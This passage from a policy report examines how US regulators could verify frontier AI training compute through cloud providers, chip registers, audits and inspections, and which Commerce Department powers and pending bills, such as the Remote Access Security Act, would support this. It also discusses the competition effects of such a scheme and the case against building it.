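| OpenAI | Cloud companies, including Microsoft | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
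| Google DeepMind | Google | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

By the middle estimates, the three developers inside larger companies use 52% of this computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic use 48%. The three developers' share could be as low as 36% or as high as 70%, but only if the errors in all five estimates pushed it in the same direction.

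The list includes no ordinary tenants, which are developers like the fictional Pellworth that rent at market prices and have no other ties to their provider. Contracts give a rough idea of how small their share is. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) tracks agreements to buy AI computing. Buyers other than OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta account for about $30 billion, or 2% of the total. The tracker probably misses small deals, and it counts some contracts at the maximum the customer might spend. Even so, ordinary tenants probably do no more than a few percent of frontier training in the United States.

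These figures don't show how much computing goes to training, because Epoch AI counts research, training and inference together. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments, not final training runs. How the large companies divide their computing internally is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts DeepMind's share of Google's computing at anywhere from a third to two-thirds, an estimate that involves "significant guesswork." The Anthropic figure relies on a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors.

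The three arrangements are also starting to overlap. SpaceX now rents chips to Anthropic and Google, and Meta has signed deals to rent from several cloud companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will find the sites and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A law would have to specify whether Anthropic or the partner was the compute provider, or each might leave the checks to the other.

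### Why a provider might overlook a violation

A developer that owns its chips has no bill from an outside provider showing how much computing it used. When a developer rents chips, both companies have a record of the bill. The provider doesn't want to undercount the hours and the customer doesn't want to be overcharged, so falsifying the figure would require both to cooperate. When a developer owns its chips, the same executives control the training team, the usage records and the staff who would report a violation. To enforce a rule, the company would have to cut off its own computing.

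Meta could plausibly hide a language model's training run by logging it as a recommendation model. The company trains large models on thousands of chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and outside researchers can't easily tell how much of its computing goes to each type of model. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier lab uses between 33% and 80% of the company's computing.

Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the AI developer and compute provider are the same company or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress. The risk is still largely theoretical, since providers have had few legal duties to report training runs and so have had little to conceal.

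A provider may depend on one customer even if it owns no stake in it. OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in contracts on AIStockWire's list. It also accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Some of the hardware would also be hard to rent to anyone else. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic with about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic is by far the largest outside user of those chips.

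Anthropic's filings for its November 2026 stock offering show how investment adds to this dependence. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon bought about $5 billion and may provide another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. A long pause could therefore reduce the value of a provider's stake in the developer as well as its cloud sales.

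Anthropic's contracts require it to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can end a contract only if the provider seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem. This protects a provider that asks unwelcome questions, because Anthropic can't respond by cancelling. But if a provider mistakenly paused Anthropic's service and a court treated that as a serious breach, the provider could lose one of its largest contracts. Legal protection for providers that follow a regulator's orders would have to cover this risk.

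SpaceX has less protection. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, but from early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Unless SpaceX wanted the chips for its own models, it would have a strong reason not to annoy Anthropic.

Still, a tied provider is easier to supervise than an in-house one. It has its own records, lawyers and legal liability, and a regulator can compare its account with the developer's. The main gap in supervision is that no single provider sees all of a large customer's work. Anthropic has built software that distributes jobs across several companies' chips to save money, so a regulator would need to combine the providers' records even if Anthropic had nothing to hide.

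### Finding undeclared hardware

A regulator has to know where a company's chips are before it can check how they are used. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to declare the location and total computing power of clusters above 10^20 operations a second. Declarations take little effort because a company knows what it has built. But Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold would miss some clusters that could train a frontier model. At 34% utilization, a cluster just below it could perform 10^26 operations in 34 days. If the threshold were 2 × 10^19, or about 20,000 H100s, an exempt cluster would need at least 170 days for the same work.

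A register of chip sales might reveal clusters that a company leaves out of its declaration. Manufacturers would report the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and owners would report resales. If a company had bought 200,000 chips and declared clusters containing 150,000, the regulator could ask where the rest were. At present, outsiders have to guess how many chips each company has bought. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them.

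Ansari thinks a register is feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips as of 2023. A regulator could also check where chips are by measuring how long they take to answer signals from servers at known locations. Ansari cites an estimate that this would cost less than $1 million over several years, not counting what companies would spend to take part.

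A register limited to sales would miss many chips, because some companies design chips for their own use. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and about three-quarters of that comes from its own chips, which therefore provide nearly a fifth of the world total. To cover these chips, manufacturers would have to register chips as they left the factory, whether or not anyone later sold them.

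### Checking how a company uses its own chips

During a spot check, an inspector could choose racks at random, compare their serial numbers with the register and ask which jobs had run on them. If 5% of the racks didn't match the company's records, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Inspections need no new technology, but Ansari points out that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. One surprise visit a year would have about a one-in-four chance of falling during a 90-day training run, and four visits would have about a two-in-three chance. Companies would therefore need to keep detailed usage logs for inspectors to examine later.

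An independent auditor could check the whole year by comparing chip purchases, electricity bills and network records with the company's list of jobs, and looking for computing that the list didn't explain. This could expose a job missing from the list, but a falsely labeled job would be harder to spot. To tell whether Meta had logged a language model as an advertising system, the auditor would probably have to examine a sample of the jobs themselves, under strict confidentiality.

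Illinois will let developers hire their own safety auditors. But when a developer does its computing in-house, no separate provider can contradict it, so the regulator should choose who audits that computing and bill the developer. A frontier developer could afford even a $10 million audit. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, and at that rate the audit would add less than 0.05% to its annual computing costs.

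Employees could expose what an auditor missed, including a deliberately mislabeled run. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose 50 employees knew about a hidden run and each had a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 92%, compared with 23% if only five employees knew. In practice, fear of losing their jobs could keep all of them quiet.

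California's protection for employees who work on safety risks may not cover a technician who notices that the company left a cluster off its declaration. Extending the protection to data-center staff and contractors would cost little, though the regulator would have to investigate some mistaken or malicious reports. Inspectors could also interview employees separately and compare their answers, another method that Baker and colleagues consider.

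### Licenses, separation and outside meters

Heim and colleagues suggest that governments might license large compute providers, as they license operators of other critical infrastructure. A license could require a company to keep logs, admit inspectors and protect whistleblowers, though it wouldn't detect violations by itself. The direct burden would mostly be paperwork and delays in opening new data centers.

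The difficulty is making the penalty credible. A regulator would be very reluctant to revoke Google's license, because that would shut down every business that relied on its cloud. It could more easily stop the company from adding AI chips until the company fixed the problem, and Heim and colleagues propose tying access to the latest chips to compliance. If a company designs its own chips, this would work only if the regulator could also stop the factory from delivering them.

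A law could also require a company to put its compliance staff in a legally separate unit with its own directors. The unit would read the meters directly and wouldn't need the parent company's permission to report violations to the regulator. Its staff's bonuses wouldn't depend on the success of the company's models. This would make it harder for an executive to alter the records secretly, but a parent that appointed the directors could still choose directors who would do what it wanted. The regulator might therefore need the power to reject appointments and dismissals.

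Heim and colleagues compare developers that own their data centers to corporations that run their own banks, and suggest that antitrust law could limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude. Making companies sell their data centers would remove more of the conflict of interest than a separate compliance unit could. It would be much more expensive, especially for Google, which designs many of the chips its own models use. Forced sales seem excessive before anyone has tried inspections and audits.

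Hardware that reported directly to an outside verifier would reduce the need to trust the company's records. The cheapest option would be to adapt the counters that chips already have. But Ansari warns that these counters were built for debugging and that the chip's firmware can access them, so a company that controlled the machines might falsify the readings. A sealed processor beside the chip would be more secure, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. A third option is to build thousands of small security blocks into each chip. They would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but companies would have to wait for new chips.

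Baker and colleagues describe devices that could be added to existing hardware, such as sensors that measure electricity use and taps that record traffic between chips. They caution that many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. A domestic regulator could start with sealed power meters to look for undeclared computing jobs, because it would also have inspectors, subpoenas and employees' testimony.

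### Effects on competition

These duties could strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They have large legal and security teams, while a smaller provider might have to hire people to comply.

Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have a limited effect on competition, because it covers only providers that can support large-scale AI and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A rough calculation supports this. At the November 2026 rental price of $2.95 an hour, a provider with 20,000 H100s could earn up to $517 million a year. A $5 million compliance program would take about 1% of that. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had about $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and the same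 program would take about 0.06% of its revenue over a year at that rate. The burden would be proportionally heavier for the smaller company, but it probably wouldn't drive it out of business.

This reply is weaker if regulators also try to catch structuring. Seferis and Fist propose recording possible training jobs starting at 10^24 operations, which about 400 H100s could perform in 90 days. A threshold that low would cover many more providers. A regulator could limit the burden by asking the smallest providers only for customer identities and chip-hours, and by giving them free reporting software. Heim and colleagues suggest that a standards agency could support open-source tools for this.

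High thresholds don't address the other competition problem, which is that the largest providers would learn more about their rivals. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and might "gain insight" into its business from its use of their computing. A detailed declaration like Pellworth's would make this worse, because Google could learn the size of Anthropic's next model, the amount of training data and the expected finishing date months before the release.

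To prevent this, developers could send those details to the regulator, while providers sent only chip counts, hours and network measurements. The regulator would need more technical staff to compare the two, but there would be few enough frontier training runs to make this manageable. Providers could also keep their compliance records away from the teams that build and sell AI models, with penalties for leaks.

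Anthropic says it is pursuing its own data centers partly to depend less on its competitors. If the law covered only rented computing, or exposed customers' plans to rival providers, it would give other developers another reason to do the same. Applying the same duties to in-house computing would remove the legal advantage of owning a data center, but the regulator would still lose an independent set of records each time a developer moved in-house.

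## What the Department of Commerce would have to do

The Department of Commerce, which contains both BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would have to do much of the work of building an American scheme. In 2024, Heim and colleagues set out what the department would need to add to President Biden's executive order on AI. By December 2026, the department had made progress mainly on foreign customers, and it would need new powers from Congress for most of the domestic work.

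### The seven tasks

Commerce would need a security standard for providers that host frontier models. Heim and colleagues suggest that NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, work on one with the industry, drawing on the practices that leading AI companies were developing under voluntary commitments to the White House. NIST could start now, but its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Commerce's export control bureau, BIS, can require overseas data centers to accept security conditions in return for advanced chips. It can't do the same for data centers in the United States, because they don't need an export license.

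The department would also have to extend customer checks to American developers. The cloud rule it proposed in 2024 covers only foreign customers and is still unfinished. The government can miss foreign customers it wants to know about. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, which came to light only when Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with Washington. That might ease the conflict with European privacy law.

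Next, Commerce would have to specify how providers verify what developers report. There is currently nothing to verify, because the federal reporting duty ended with Biden's order. That order required developers to report a model's training compute, any use of biological sequence data and the results of safety tests, but it included no way to check them. A provider could now check training compute reasonably well, but it would need an official method. The estimate for Pellworth, the fictional developer in the worked check, was above or below the threshold depending on the utilization assumed, so two providers could disagree about whether the same customer had broken the law.

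A harder task is deciding when a developer may use computing power at a given scale. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider might pause a run that exceeds the amount of computing a developer is approved for, or act when a model is already causing harm. They would also consider a pause if the developer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need special licenses. The first rule assumes that the government approves training runs, which it does not. A lighter rule would require only proof that the developer had notified an agency. Heim and colleagues also want thresholds that account for a model's training data, its number of users and how freely it can act without supervision, but a provider can't see most of that.

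Providers and regulators would then need formal channels for reporting suspicions and passing on orders. Commerce could arrange much of this on a voluntary basis, with a secure way to send records and a contact at each provider who can be reached at night.

It is also unclear who would make the decisions. BIS runs the November rule on remote access, but says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. If the White House called a provider and asked it to pause a customer, the provider would need to know whether it had to obey.

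Heim and colleagues propose a central office within Commerce to manage AI risk and deal with providers and developers. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar office overseen by a new under secretary, but the scheme would also need someone to receive providers' referrals.

### What three existing laws allow

Suppose Pellworth is an American company, owned by Americans, and is training its unreported model in Virginia. Commerce might look to three laws for the power to make Pellworth's compute provider stop the training.

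The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, and must renew the emergency every year. The 2024 cloud rule is based on IEEPA, but IEEPA gives Commerce no obvious power over Pellworth. If Pellworth had foreign investors, officials could argue that those investors had an interest in its contracts, but the officials would still have to show that the threat came largely from abroad. Heim and colleagues add that relying on IEEPA means keeping the country in a permanent state of emergency, which critics could call overreach.

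The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 applies to American companies. It lets the government demand information to assess the country's industrial base, and Biden used it in an executive order to make developers report large training runs and computing clusters. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but Trump revoked the order before BIS finished the rule. Heim and colleagues think the DPA is not enough to support continuing information sharing and verification. A company that willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, which is small for a frontier developer, and those responsible risk up to a year in prison.

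Another part of the DPA lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers when national defense requires it. An administration could try to use this to take Pellworth's chips for defense work, but the government would have to need them. The provision was not designed to punish a customer for failing to file a notice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) (BIS, 2025). The Act covers exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Pellworth's chips stay in Virginia and its customer contract is domestic, so none of these takes place.

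As an exception, ECRA lets BIS control some of what Americans do to support foreign weapons programs and military intelligence, even without an export. In 2025, BIS warned that giving customers access to advanced chips for training AI could require a license if it might serve those purposes in China or another embargoed country, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A Virginia provider could therefore need a license to serve a Chinese military laboratory, but the exception doesn't help with Pellworth.

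Commerce could interpret one of these laws broadly and wait for someone to sue. That has become riskier since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. A provider that had lost millions of dollars a day because of a pause would have good reason to sue.

### How Commerce got two models withdrawn

Commerce has taken an American company's models out of use without going through a compute provider. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. According to Chen (2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*), the order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign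 access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

Anthropic disputed the rationale but complied, and suspended access to both models. The department had threatened it with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). An order that formally covered only foreigners could easily affect everyone, because a company that serves the public online often doesn't know its users' nationality. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review.

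The legal basis for the order was doubtful. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that Commerce sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license. The letter relied on the controls against foreign military intelligence and covered sending or taking the models out of the country. But when someone uses a chatbot, they receive only its answers, and the model stays where it is. IAPS finds it unclear whether the letter covered such use, or whether existing law would have allowed it to. These questions remained open because Anthropic complied and Commerce withdrew the order within three weeks.

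A similar letter might disrupt a training run if Pellworth employed foreign engineers. BIS could try to require a license before those engineers saw certain technical information, because the export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Losing the engineers could stall the work, but Pellworth could continue with American staff, and its provider would have no duty to stop the run.

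The episode is also a reason not to base a domestic scheme on export law. ECRA exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. That may make sense for decisions about shipments of missile parts, but a company ordered to stop its main business should be able to challenge the evidence promptly.

### What Congress is considering

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access under ECRA. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links its passage to a perceived gap in BIS's powers over cloud computing. That gap may be large, since IAPS calculates that if China rents the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as it reportedly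 does, it has about 60% more advanced computing power than it would without renting.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of an item under U.S. export controls over a network from a different location, if the secretary of commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The chips can be anywhere, so BIS could regulate a Shanghai company's use of a data center in Virginia, which the November rule probably doesn't cover. BIS could also regulate a French company's use of the same data center.

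The House definition includes negligent access, so a provider that carelessly failed to find out who its customer was might face civil penalties. The standard of intent for criminal cases would stay the same. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that providers would need strong customer checks to comply, and that these wouldn't amount to surveillance because they wouldn't show the government what customers store or run. That answers the surveillance objection to identity checks, but not to monitoring workloads.

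The Senate's version, S. 3519, is narrower. According to IAPS, it covers only infrastructure as a service, and only for customers tied to China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A Chinese company could avoid it by training a model on a managed platform, where the provider supplies the software tools as well as the chips. IAPS wants the Senate to include such platforms. The House text appears to go further and cover access to finished software, which would give BIS clear authority over foreigners' use of American AI models. IAPS urges Congress to define that power carefully, since the executive branch might otherwise keep relying on laws that don't fit.

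Neither version would help with Pellworth, because both require a foreign customer.

Congress may act sooner through the defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that three export-control bills were set to join the Senate's version. By December 3, congressional leaders had agreed to include them and the last committee chairman had signed off, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

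The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also address Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers. The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips.

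The defense bill that a senior House Republican released on December 8 would make Commerce require a license for remote access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Commerce's November rule already includes this requirement, but a statute would make it harder for a later administration to drop. The House could vote on the bill within days.

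The bill might still change or fail. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and last year Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to have a similar chip measure removed. But the lopsided vote on RASA suggests controls on China are among the less divisive parts of the bill. Nvidia is already preparing for tighter controls. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

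Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will expire. The sponsors of RASA and the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce them, in a House with a Democratic majority.

### What a new statute would need

The statute would first have to specify a rule for developers to follow, so that providers have something to compare their counts of operations with. It could create a federal requirement to report large training runs, or direct providers to check compliance with state reporting requirements.

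Commerce would then have to define which companies do the checking, including developers that own their data centers, and decide who is responsible when several companies run a data center together. It could set and revise the threshold by regulation, but Congress should require it to publish its reasons and to review the threshold by a set date, so that the figure doesn't go out of date as the banks' cash threshold did.

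Providers would need clear authority to compare their records with a customer's declaration, and a duty to refer serious discrepancies. The statute should limit providers to usage records and network measurements unless officials have a warrant. It should also specify who may see the information and for what purpose. If tax investigators or intelligence agencies could search it freely, customers would have good reason to resist the scheme, and foreign customers would have good reason to leave.

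The power to stop a run needs the most precise wording. A provision might let Commerce order a provider to pause a particular job if the department has strong evidence that the developer failed to report the job and refuses to correct the failure. The order could expire after ten days unless a judge extended it. The developer would see the unclassified evidence and could get its computing back by filing an accurate report. This power is much narrower than one to stop any training the government considers dangerous, but it would be enough for Pellworth. Congress could decide separately whether to license training runs.

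The statute would also have to settle who pays for mistakes, how far it overrides state laws, and how Commerce will fund the work. The House version of RASA gives BIS a large new area to regulate but provides no money for it.

### Staff and expertise

In fiscal 2024, BIS had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees to license and police American exports, from chips to machine tools. Anthropic spent about the same amount on computing every three days in the second quarter of 2026.

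Even so, a compute scheme would not need an enormous staff. In the worked check, a classifier flagged 59 of 1,000 large jobs, or 14 if the provider first ruled out the small ones. If each case occupied three specialists for a month, four people could handle the 14 cases within a year, and about 15 people could handle all 59. The office would also have to inspect companies' own data centers, write rules and defend its decisions in court. At an assumed $300,000 per person, including overheads, an office of 100 would cost $30 million a year, or about 16% of BIS's 2024 budget.

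Hiring the right people would be harder. The office would need engineers who could judge from the network traffic between two clusters whether both were training the same model, and AI companies pay such engineers far more than the government does. BIS staff also have other work. The November rule gave them license applications from five more countries and from data centers with Chinese customers, and the defense bill would add chip tracking. Because BIS is small, it would probably put off a domestic reporting violation while its staff worked on smuggling.

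NIST could supply some of the expertise. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed in 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST could write the method for counting operations, test the software that sorts workloads and publish its error rates. It would be better to leave enforcement to BIS, which already has investigators and could handle referrals, because developers might stop volunteering information to NIST if it could penalize them.

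### Other homes for the scheme

Heim and colleagues see an advantage in having the same department promote the industry and manage its risks, because it would take a balanced view. This could also be a conflict of interest. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it said the country was committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress gave the regulatory work to a separate body after years of criticism that the commission was too close to the industry.

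An independent agency could specialize in AI and would have less reason than Commerce to protect exports. But Congress would have to create it, and it might take years to hire staff and write its first rules. Its independence would also be uncertain, because the Trump administration has dismissed members of independent commissions and argued that the president may do so at will. A sensible compromise would be to start with an office inside Commerce that has a separate budget and a director who doesn't report to the officials who promote exports.

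States could move faster because their laws already impose the duties that a provider would check. New York's new AI office sits within the department that supervises banks, whose staff know how to examine a company's customer checks. The legislature could require providers that do business in the state to confirm large developers' filings. But a state would struggle to inspect data centers outside its borders and cannot control chip exports. Providers might face different thresholds and methods of counting in different states, and a state might be sued for regulating business beyond its borders. The federal administration has also been trying to override state AI laws. States seem better suited to requiring records than to ordering a shutdown that would affect users across the country.

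### The case against building it

Opponents could reasonably ask what problem the scheme would solve. No American developer is publicly known to have hidden a frontier training run from a regulator. Only a few companies can carry out such a run, and the government could ask them directly, with penalties for lying. If officials are more worried about what models do after release, the money might be better spent on testing them, investigating incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

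The absence of violations isn't very informative, because until recently there were few reporting rules to break. Asking companies directly works only for those the government has thought to ask. Still, these two points weaken the case for an elaborate system: no violations have been found, and the government can get some information just by asking. The case is weaker still if efficient developers can increasingly stay below the threshold.

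A more serious objection is that the government could misuse the power to cut off computing. Officials might threaten a developer because of its politics, because it refused a defense contract, or to favor a competitor. The order to Anthropic showed how much pressure an administration can apply even with doubtful legal authority. Working through providers would let an administration apply such pressure faster and more reliably, because it would no longer need the developer's cooperation.

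Supporters could reply that a statute with hearings and deadlines would be safer than leaving officials to improvise with export law. That is persuasive only if the statute also limits the existing powers under export law. Otherwise, an administration could use whichever law had fewer safeguards.

These objections apply much less to record keeping. A requirement to retain usage records for several years would cost providers little and give the government no new way to shut anyone down. Congress could pass that requirement first and see whether the records revealed an unreported run before deciding whether to grant stronger powers.

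### Tasks, powers and progress

| Task | What Commerce can do now | Power it lacks | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set security standards for providers | Write voluntary standards through NIST; attach conditions to chip exports | To bind data centers in the United States | Conditions for some overseas data centers; no binding standard for domestic frontier providers |
| Check domestic frontier customers | Request information under the DPA | To require continuing customer checks | None; the 2024 rule covers only foreign customers and is unfinished |
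| Specify how to verify developers' reports | Develop and test methods through NIST | A federal reporting duty, and authority to make providers check it | The federal reporting duty ended in January 2025 |
| Decide when developers may use computing at scale | Require export licenses that affect some foreign customers | To set limits for American developers | The November rule covers overseas data centers serving companies from embargoed countries |
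| Open channels with providers | Agree on voluntary contacts and procedures | To require referrals and protect the providers that make them | No mandatory channel for domestic violations |
| Settle who decides | Assign roles within the department | To order a pause in domestic training, with a hearing and appeal | No domestic procedure; several agencies shaped the November rule |
| Create a central office | Reorganize existing staff | A dedicated budget and legal powers | The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary but has not passed |
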